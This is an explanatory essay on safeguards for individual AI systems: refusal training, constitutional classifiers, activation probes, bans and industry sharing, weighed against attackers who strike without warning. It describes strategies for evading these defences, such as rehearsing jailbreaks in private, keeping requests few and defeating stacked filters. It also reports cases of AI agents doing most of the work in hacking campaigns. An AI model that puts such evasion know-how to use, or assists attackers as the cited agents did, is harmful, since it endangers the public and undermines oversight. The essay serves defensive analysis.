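# Safeguards on individual AI systems against capable attackers who strike without warning

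## What the safeguards are, who attacks them, and where a defence can act

When a company offers a capable AI model to the public, people who want to do harm can use it too. A model that teaches virology to a student can also help someone who wants to make a pathogen, and a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the software's owner. Companies therefore add safeguards. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading systems, the most common are training the model to refuse malicious requests and monitoring conversations to catch harmful answers before the user sees them. These are per-system safeguards, meaning protections in or around one AI system that check each exchange as it happens.

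A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work on only a single question, while a universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the method be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, and that it produce the answers an unrestricted model would give. Universal jailbreaks matter because serious harm usually takes many steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them. The Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined up to October 2025. Later results are more mixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its testers broke two of four leading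 models for under $300 each but did not break the other two.

### One request through a guarded system

Clymer and colleagues built their argument around a hypothetical developer with the defences they expected leading companies to use. Suppose a user asks this developer's assistant for help with one step in building a weapon. The developer checked the user's identity when they opened their account.

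The request goes first to an input classifier. A classifier is a model that scores an input, an output or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. If the input classifier marks the request as harmful, the system logs the incident and rejects the request without passing it to the assistant.

A stricter classifier stops more attacks, but it also has a higher false positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges it wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles ten million harmless exchanges a day would block ten thousand of them. In a 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block out of caution. The company made this band wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models and accepted more false positives as a result.

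Some requests are hard to classify wherever the line is drawn. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. One category in between, "high-risk dual use", includes developing working exploits, which is routine for a professional with permission to test a client's network but criminal for someone without it. Their requests can be worded identically and differ only in who is asking and under what authority, and a classifier given only the exchange has little evidence about either. Anthropic expects to block such requests until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

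If the weapon request gets past the input classifier, the next safeguard is the assistant's trained refusal. The developer has trained the assistant to follow written principles that forbid help with large-scale harm. This protection is part of the model's parameters, whereas the classifiers are separate programs around it.

If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together. The answer gives it information the input classifier lacked, which matters because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. If the output classifier flags the exchange, the system withholds the answer and logs a second kind of incident.

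In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests in the log lead to a temporary suspension of the account. If the user continues, the developer warns them and then bans the account, and the identity check makes it difficult to return under another name. If the incidents are serious enough, a staff member reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

All of these later steps start from an exchange that a classifier flagged. An attacker whose jailbreak gets past both classifiers at the first attempt creates no incident, so the developer has no reason to suspend anyone. If the provider stored the conversation, staff or software may examine it later, which Anthropic lists among its safeguards as "offline monitoring", but by then the user has the answer. The hypothetical developer can also learn of jailbreaks by paying rewards for them or finding them on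 the internet, and it updates its models every 24 hours to resist the ones it knows. This helps only after someone else has found and disclosed the jailbreak, or the attacker has used it carelessly.

Stacking several imperfect protections helps because an attacker has to get past all of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this "defence-in-depth" and give the example of a model with safety training, input and output filters, and content monitors. If three layers each let through one harmful request in ten, and their failures were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. That independence is doubtful when the attacker is skilled, because a skilled attacker looks for an input that defeats the whole stack. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks even after companies had added layers, though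 the extra layers made the search longer.

### Three attackers

The value of a jailbreak depends on who holds it. Uplift is how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of causing harm, compared with having no such system. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools an attacker already has, and gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal, but one that finds it today gives no uplift because every scanner detects it.

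Clymer and colleagues define a *novice* as one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt at misuse only if the person works at it for more than two weeks. AI can help novices a lot because it supplies knowledge they lack. In one study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. But a novice is unlikely to be able to invent a jailbreak and will probably depend on one that others have published or put up for sale, so the hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. A novice also has trouble telling a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

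A *skilled and funded group* can develop its own jailbreak and keep it secret. The Institute found that an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one system. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for someone with no experience but a very small expense for an organisation with paid staff. The group can also hire people with the two kinds of expertise that Anthropic distinguishes in its analysis of jailbreaks: skill at handling language models, which helps to get past the safeguards, and knowledge of the field in question, which helps to turn the answers into a working attack. Its specialists may gain less from each answer than a novice would, but they start much closer to being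 able to carry out an attack.

A *state* has powers that a private group cannot easily buy. It issues identity documents, so it can give its agents genuine papers in false names and defeat many identity checks. The threat of being reported to the authorities does not deter its agents, because they work for the authorities. A state can also pay for the staff and computers to run or train its own models, and the Institute notes that the cost of building a system with any given capability has historically fallen fast. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, groups associated with states already use AI tools to assist in cyber operations.

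There is much more published evidence about novices than about funded groups or intelligence services. Companies estimate the strength of their safeguards with a red team, a group they engage to attack a system and find its weaknesses before others use them. Clymer and colleagues require the team's members to be more competent, on average, than individual novices, so the time they need to get past the safeguards is a cautious estimate of what a novice would need. It is not a cautious estimate for an intelligence service. Clymer and colleagues do not use it as one, because they assume in their safety case that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices. A developer making the same argument about funded groups would need a stronger red team and assumptions that are much harder to defend.

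### Four levels of defence

A defence can act on a single exchange, on all of a provider's users, across several providers, or in society at large. These levels differ in what the defender can observe and in whether the defence still works when the attacker switches to another AI system.

At the level of a single exchange, the defender can see the request, the answer and perhaps the earlier conversation. A typical defence is an output classifier, which has the advantage of acting before the user receives anything, without needing a history of bad behaviour. If the classifier misses a harmful answer, nothing else at this level will stop that answer.

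In a provider-level defence, one company uses evidence from many exchanges or accounts, or decides who may use a capability. Looking across all its users gives the company more evidence than a single exchange would. The account ban is a familiar example, but it requires an earlier offence, which an attacker may take care not to commit. A rule that only verified professionals may use the most dangerous functions is also a provider-level defence, but it applies to everyone before they have done anything.

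An attacker banned by one company can move to another, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Companies have begun to respond together. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The firms have used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks, among other things, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the scale to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

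Sharing reaches only the companies that take part. In testimony in June, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include the developer of Grok 4.5, one of the two models that broke in FAR.AI's tests. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either, since the other model that broke was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

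Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter, are harder to protect at all the levels described so far. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such a model and switch off any filters around it. The developer cannot repair weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. It also cannot see users' conversations with those copies, so it cannot ban suspicious accounts or tell other companies about new jailbreaks.

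A society-wide defence is a measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging, whichever AI the attacker used. In cybersecurity, this means strengthening the computers that attackers might target. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for such an effort in an open letter in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The signatories believe there is only "a limited window" to do this, and they want governments to coordinate the work and help fund it, though the letter does not propose an amount.

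The UK AI Security Institute says that good safeguards on the most capable models can delay the day when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of a capability, or anticipate it, and when malicious actors can make practical use of it. On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker will eventually defeat it, provided that society uses the extra time to prepare.

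Many existing defences rely on defenders having a chance to learn from an attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) observes that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The Frontier Model Forum defines incident response as containing an incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it, which can begin only after someone has identified the incident. Both are valuable against an attacker who tries repeatedly, or against the many who copy a method after it becomes public. But an attacker who prepares in private and needs to succeed only once may give defenders nothing to learn from until the harm is under way. Which of these levels can still prevent harm when an attack comes without warning?

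## What it means for an attack to come without warning

"Without warning" can refer to at least four kinds of surprise, and a defence that works well against one may be useless against another.

### Four kinds of surprise

An attacker may use a *new method*, such as a jailbreak the provider has never seen. The attacker may rely on *hidden preparation*, doing the trial and error where the defender cannot observe it. An attack may need so *few requests* that no pattern forms in the provider's records. Or it may cause *fast harm*, before anyone can respond. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

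A novice might stumble on an original jailbreak by trying one wording after another on a public chatbot, then ask hundreds of questions for a project that will last months. Only the method of this attack is surprising. The provider could have observed every failed attempt, and it has hundreds of requests to examine and plenty of time.

Attackers could also prepare in secret without a new method. A group might practise a well-known jailbreak on its own copy of an open-weight model until it makes no mistakes, then turn to a commercial service. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wants companies to give their red teams this advantage. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), he suggests that testers could build a mock-up of a provider's defences from open-source models and practise on that. If an attacker does the same, the provider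 sees none of the early failures that would have been its first sign of trouble.

An attack that uses few requests can be unoriginal and slow. For example, someone might copy a jailbreak from a public forum, get one useful answer and spend the next year acting on it. But an attacker who needs only one answer may still have to send many requests to get it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models answered each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times, without any jailbreak. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer to 74% with 10,000. A patient attacker might therefore get the answer they need by asking thousands of times, but that many repeated requests make a very visible pattern. To keep the number low, the attacker needs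 a method that works almost at once, which is a reason to rehearse in private.

Harm can come quickly even when nothing is secret, as with newly announced software flaws. A software maker publishes a flaw along with its repair, so attackers and defenders can learn of it on the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could turn such flaws into working attacks in hours rather than the weeks this used to take. Defenders may not have time to repair every machine, even though they know what is coming.

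An attacker's skill is separate from all four. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty companies and government agencies, and the agent did 80–90% of the work. The attackers were capable, yet at the peak they sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025.

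An unskilled person, by contrast, may give almost no sign of a coming attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find, overnight, a flaw that would let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. An attacker's skill makes surprise easier, particularly when surprise requires a new method, but a defender cannot infer either from the other.

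### The time condition

Some defences react to an attack and others are in place before it starts. An account ban, for example, is a reaction. Let *D* be the time the defender needs to detect the attack, *A* the time to act on that knowledge, and *W* the warning time, which runs from the attacker's first observable act to the harm. A reactive defence can prevent the harm only if

*D* + *A* < *W*.

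To stop an attack, the defender's response time must be shorter than the warning the attack gives. If a provider takes five days to recognise a suspicious pattern and two more to confirm it and close the accounts, it can stop an attack that gives ten days' warning but not one that gives six.

The four kinds of surprise change different parts of this inequality. Hidden preparation shortens *W* because the first act that the defender could observe comes later, and fast harm shortens it because the harm comes sooner. A new method or a small number of requests mostly lengthens *D*, because the defender takes longer to recognise the evidence or never does. *A* depends largely on the defender's staff and procedures, although a new method can lengthen it too if the provider has to develop a repair.

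Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since a banned user may come back under another name. The deadline also depends on the response. A ban helps only while the attacker still needs answers. After that, the provider can do nothing more by itself, but the police can still act until the harm occurs. *W* also differs between defenders. The developer of an open-weight model cannot observe someone running it at home, but a laboratory supplier may notice what that person orders.

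Defences already in place do not depend on anyone responding in time. An output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it, and a patched computer resists an attack even if nobody knows it is happening. But the designers had to build these defences before they saw the attacker's method. A classifier trained on known jailbreaks may not recognise an unfamiliar one, and the provider cannot be sure whether it will until somebody tries.

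### Three attacks under the time condition

The condition is easiest to meet for a novice working on a biological weapon. A serious project would probably take months, and Greenblatt assumes the novice would need at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. Suppose the project takes sixteen weeks and the novice asks the last question in week ten. A provider that detects the misuse in week three and bans the user in week four denies the novice six weeks of help. If the provider detects it only in week twelve, a ban achieves nothing, but the authorities still have four weeks to find the person. Even the one-month response time that Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily for their example fits within such a project.

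The provider can see the novice's requests from the first day, but if they look like a student's questions, it may not detect the attack until the project is over, if ever.

Whether defenders can outpace a criminal hacking campaign depends on which harm they hope to prevent. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another system on it. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions a case from the same report in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

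Detection is far slower than this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median "dwell time", which is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects them, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Fourteen days is nearly 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The comparison is rough, because it sets a median against a mean and the two firms investigate different incidents, but correcting for these differences could not plausibly close the gap.

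Defenders have even less time in some cases because criminal groups increasingly divide the work. The median time between one group breaking in and handing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs occurred in 9% of the 2025 investigations, so the figure doesn't describe a typical intrusion. These timings also don't show how AI has affected hacking. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

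A campaign, however, consists of many intrusions, so a response that comes too late for the first victim may still protect later ones. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. A ban in early January could have cut the campaign short. But Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts after Gambit Security, an outside firm, came forward with its findings. The model had warned the user about malicious intent before it complied. On this account, there were weeks of warning, and *D* was the part of the response that took too long.

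Espionage can be slower still, with a median dwell time of 122 days in Mandiant's cases, because spies want to stay in a network rather than damage it quickly. Even so, the state-sponsored campaign of 2025 succeeded against a small number of its targets. After detecting it, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it identified them.

Suppose a user asks a single question of a system better than any human expert, and the answer contains the one thing the user lacked for an attack. The provider's warning time is the time between receiving the question and delivering the answer, perhaps a few seconds. Refusal training and classifiers can act that quickly, but a ban would come too late.

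The time between the AI system's answer and the attack depends on the field. A user who gets a design for a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so suppliers and police may have weeks to notice something, although nobody has told them to look. A user who gets a working exploit may run it within the hour.

### Which surprise defeats which defence

The table shows how each of the four kinds of surprise, taken alone, affects the levels of defence. It lists bans and limits on access separately, although both are provider-level defences.

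| Surprise | Refusal training and filters on each exchange | One provider's monitoring and bans | Warnings shared between providers | Access only for verified users | Society-wide defences already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Often fail | Weaker, though odd conduct may still stand out | Fail until someone discovers the method | Holds, unless the new method is a way to pass verification | Usually hold |
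| Hidden preparation | Weaker, because the first live attempt is likelier to work | Miss the rehearsal but may catch the use | Miss the rehearsal but may help once someone catches the use | Holds | Hold |
| Few requests | Hold, because they check every exchange | Usually fail | Usually fail | Holds | Hold |
| Fast harm | Hold, because they act before the answer arrives | Fail if the response takes longer than the warning time | Fail in most cases | Holds | Hold, but emergency measures come too late |

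The two right-hand columns look strong partly because the table covers only surprise. Verification at one company does not stop an attacker who uses another company's model, or a verified user who turns out to be malicious. Society-wide defences work only where someone has paid for them and put them in place, so a repair does not protect a hospital that has not installed it.

Filters and bans fail under different conditions, so a provider is better protected with both than with either alone. But an attacker can get past both by using a new method that defeats the filter, rehearsing in secret so that the first attempt is more likely to succeed, and sending few requests, which leaves little evidence for monitoring to detect.

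This combination carries a risk for the attacker. In Greenblatt's scheme, the testers can only hope that what they learned on a mock-up transfers to the real system. If it does not, the first live attempt may set off a classifier and give the defenders the warning that the attacker was trying to avoid.

### Whether a few answers could be enough

Greenblatt bases his proposal for preventing misuse on the assumption that causing serious harm takes many requests. He expects a language model to help would-be bioterrorists as a willing expert would, through many hours of advice, and doubts that five minutes of advice would get them far. Each request is another chance to catch the user, so even a monitor that misses most requests will probably catch one in time. Greenblatt says that he is not a biosecurity expert and that whether his assumption holds depends on which steps in making a bioweapon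 are hard.

In January 2024 Adam Gleave of FAR.AI replied in a comment on Greenblatt's post. He agreed that layers of filtering, monitoring and identity checks were the best approach for the near term, but objected that once systems surpass human experts in fields related to weapons or cybercrime, a handful of requests that slipped past the defences might be dangerous. A novice needs hours of tutoring to catch up with experts, but a short answer from such a system might contain something no expert could have told them. Gleave saw early signs of such systems in AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and thought that drug-discovery systems might soon be better than experts at finding toxic substances.

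Gleave added that these systems would attract stronger attackers. A state has little reason to break the safeguards of a model that only matches human experts, because it can hire the experts. If the model is better than anyone the state could hire, the effort becomes worthwhile. The defender would then have to let fewer harmful requests through while facing more capable attackers. Gleave was "somewhat gloomy" about whether layered defences would hold up indefinitely. He suspected that, in the long run, developers would need either to find a more principled solution to security or to refrain from training such models.

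Greenblatt accepted the reasoning but questioned the timing. He replied that such systems might arrive only after AI had already transformed the world, for example by making all human labour obsolete, and that humans might then not have to deal with the problem. The main exception he could imagine was a specialised system that designs drugs, viruses or proteins and does most of the work from start to finish. He hoped that its uses would be narrow enough to allow extra precautions, such as having a person screen every request. Such screening would change the time condition in the defender's favour, because the provider would withhold each answer until someone had read the request. He still called the prospect "pretty scary overall".

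In a footnote to his post, Greenblatt considered a threat that needs only 1 to 30 requests. A model might occasionally produce a very good high-level idea, or point the user to the ideal source as a much better search engine would. He thought this probably would not help a bioterrorist much, but he allowed that the whole disagreement might depend on this question.

Evidence since then supports parts of both positions, and nearly all of it comes from hacking. States began using AI systems before those systems were better than their own experts. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 seems to have wanted speed and cheap labour, since its human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points in each intrusion campaign. So Gleave's stronger attackers arrived earlier than his argument required. They also sent thousands of requests, as Greenblatt would have expected.

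In the Mexican case, investigators recovered records from the attacker's servers. Check Point Research counted 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about 120 prompts per agency. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and detailed tax records. It attributes the attack to a small group rather than one person.

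Greenblatt suggested that limiting criminal requests to 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage from cybercrime below $100 million. Even if every command counts as a request, the Mexican operation used only about 5% of that number. Stolen records have no agreed price, so the case does not refute his estimate, but it suggests that a provider should not treat the first few thousand requests as tolerable. A thousand prompts are still more than enough to form a pattern.

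Mythos Preview reduces the number of prompts much further. Carlini and colleagues gave the model one paragraph of instructions, and it made almost all of its discoveries without further human help. One was a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In this field at least, something close to the capability Gleave described has arrived while human labour is far from obsolete, which weakens Greenblatt's reply about timing. Anthropic at first released the model only to a limited group of partners and open-source developers, a step similar to the precautions Greenblatt had in mind for specialised systems.

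Two details make the case less alarming for a provider that monitors its users. First, the OpenBSD flaw came out of about a thousand runs costing just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. An attacker who wants a flaw in one particular well-defended product may therefore have to start hundreds of runs, while one who will accept any vulnerable target may need very few. Second, an agent can work for hours after a single prompt, as it did in the overnight exploits, reading code, running programs and testing its ideas. A provider that hosts the model can examine this activity while it continues.

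There is much less evidence for biology. The hacking cases are little guide to how many answers a weapon would require, and Greenblatt's figure of hundreds remains one informed person's judgement. The choice of defence depends heavily on this number. If attackers need hundreds of answers, monitoring and bans can make up for a filter that lets some harmful answers through, but if they need fewer than thirty, the provider depends far more on safeguards that stop a new method the first time someone uses it.

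## How well the safeguards on a single system hold

Refusal training and classifiers can stop an attack at the first request. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much about how they build these safeguards and how often testers get past them. The most detailed evidence is on biological and chemical weapons, where the companies have built some of their strongest defences.

### From refusal training to constitutional classifiers

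In refusal training, which takes place after a model has learned to predict text, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model then usually declines plainly worded harmful requests it has not seen before, but it is much worse at declining jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose only protection was refusal training. It refused 14% of their jailbreak attempts.

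The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, added two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. They call these constitutional classifiers because the training starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what content is permitted and forbidden. The version for chemical weapons permits content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content such as advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what is permitted helps keep the classifier from flagging everything that mentions chemistry.

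A classifier needs far more examples than a set of rules contains, so language models write them. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the rules, then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they have another model invent new attacks. They also add a large amount of harmless material to reduce false positives. If the company begins to worry about a new kind of weapon, it can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for somebody to misuse the system.

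The output classifier works while the assistant is still writing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users see the tokens as they appear. Checking only the finished answer would mean making users wait for it, so the classifier gives a new score after every token. Let *y* = 1 if the complete answer is harmful and *y* = 0 if it is harmless. After *k* tokens, the classifier estimates

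*p*ₖ = P(*y* = 1 | the first *k* tokens).

Training penalises the gap between *p*ₖ and *y* at every *k*, so the classifier has to predict from the opening of an answer how it will end. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as *p*ₖ exceeds a threshold and does not resume it, so a single high score early in a harmless answer ruins it. Training therefore shifts gradually from judging each *p*ₖ separately to judging the highest score so far.

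Stopping an answer late is also a problem, because the system cannot take back text that is already on the user's screen. During testing, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to this error.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic recruited outside attackers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a report could be paid up to $15,000. Participants knew the system's general design. For most of the programme they could also learn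 which of their answers had met the standard, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get, and then try again.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and therefore report "over 3,000" hours. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and only nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even with all their reports combined. Participants achieved the highest scores mostly by exploiting the automatic grading, so the scores may overstate how much useful help they obtained.

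These results came from a system that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it too strict for any company to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version that needed less computing, and tested it on requests about chemical weapons. The new classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. The attempts used techniques that the developers had kept out of the training data, so this is the paper's best measure of how the classifiers handle a new method. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

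The paper's two main results describe different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version without finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers tested the usable version with a fixed set of automated attacks rather than people who could adapt to it, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. When they applied the same improvements to rules for all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic has since reported that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

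### Judging the whole exchange

The original input classifier read only the request, and the output classifier read only the answer. Testers found jailbreaks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, an exchange classifier that replaces the pair and reads the answer, as it is generated, together with the request. This made jailbreaks harder to find but increased the computation the safeguards require by half.

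To reduce the cost, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange, and a larger one examines only those that the small one flags. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computing time but does not block a user, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. In the first version of this design, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. Together with other efficiency improvements, the change cut the cost to less than a fifth of that of the single exchange classifier.

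The first stage became cheaper still when the researchers replaced it with a *linear probe*. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learns in training, and σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The assistant computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

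Training the probe is difficult because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same paragraph of harmless chemistry, but only one may become dangerous. A simple training rule would push the probe towards scoring that shared paragraph at 50%. The researchers' rule instead gives the most weight to the tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm. The probe is then not penalised for scoring the harmless opening of a dangerous answer as harmless, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm. The training also averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

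In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to differ in their mistakes more than two separate classifiers do, which partly addresses the worry that stacked protections will all fail on the same input. But the researchers measured this overlap on stored jailbreaks from earlier red-teaming, and an attacker trying to defeat both at once may find more inputs that fool both.

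Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with a bounty programme like the one in 2025, but with eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as a serious weakness if, on more than five questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
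|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system had been as weak as the old pair, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that they are stronger. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the bounties, the questions and the protected models changed between tests.

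The time that successful testers needed improved less clearly. The four jailbreaks that got answers to every question from the old pair of classifiers took 27 hours each on average, while the one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious weaknesses in the two-stage version took 33 hours to find on average. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, but the person who found its only serious weakness needed 30, which is less than a working week. This is still progress, because someone had been faster on every earlier design.

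In half a million queries, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the two-stage version. But a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The figures for the final system come from the same kind of programme, so its clean record is weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do.

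### The newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI now use probes on their leading models. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 begin with a probe that screens the model's activations. Anthropic released the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's most capable public model. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it.

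OpenAI has also strengthened refusal training. In tests without classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% of those seeking the most severe biological help and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59%. The comparison favours Astra because attacker models had designed the jailbreaks to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Still, half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks it was trained on.

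OpenAI then ran an automated search for attacks on the whole system, including its classifiers. One part of the search used computing power equivalent to running a single A100, a chip common in AI data centres, for 200,000 hours (almost 23 years). The search had access to the model's reasoning and to the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

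The UK government's testers had more success against an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026), an outside test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but according to the study's summary, the remaining weakness is larger than the overall figures suggest. This matters because an attacker doesn't need a high average success rate across thousands of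 requests, only answers to the few that their plan depends on.

### The argument that a capable attacker gets through

The argument has four premises. The developer must build the safeguard before the attacker arrives, so the attacker can adapt to it. The attacker can fail as often as they like. They need to succeed only once, so the safeguard has to work every time. The developer cannot make the safeguard extremely strict, because ordinary users would suffer.

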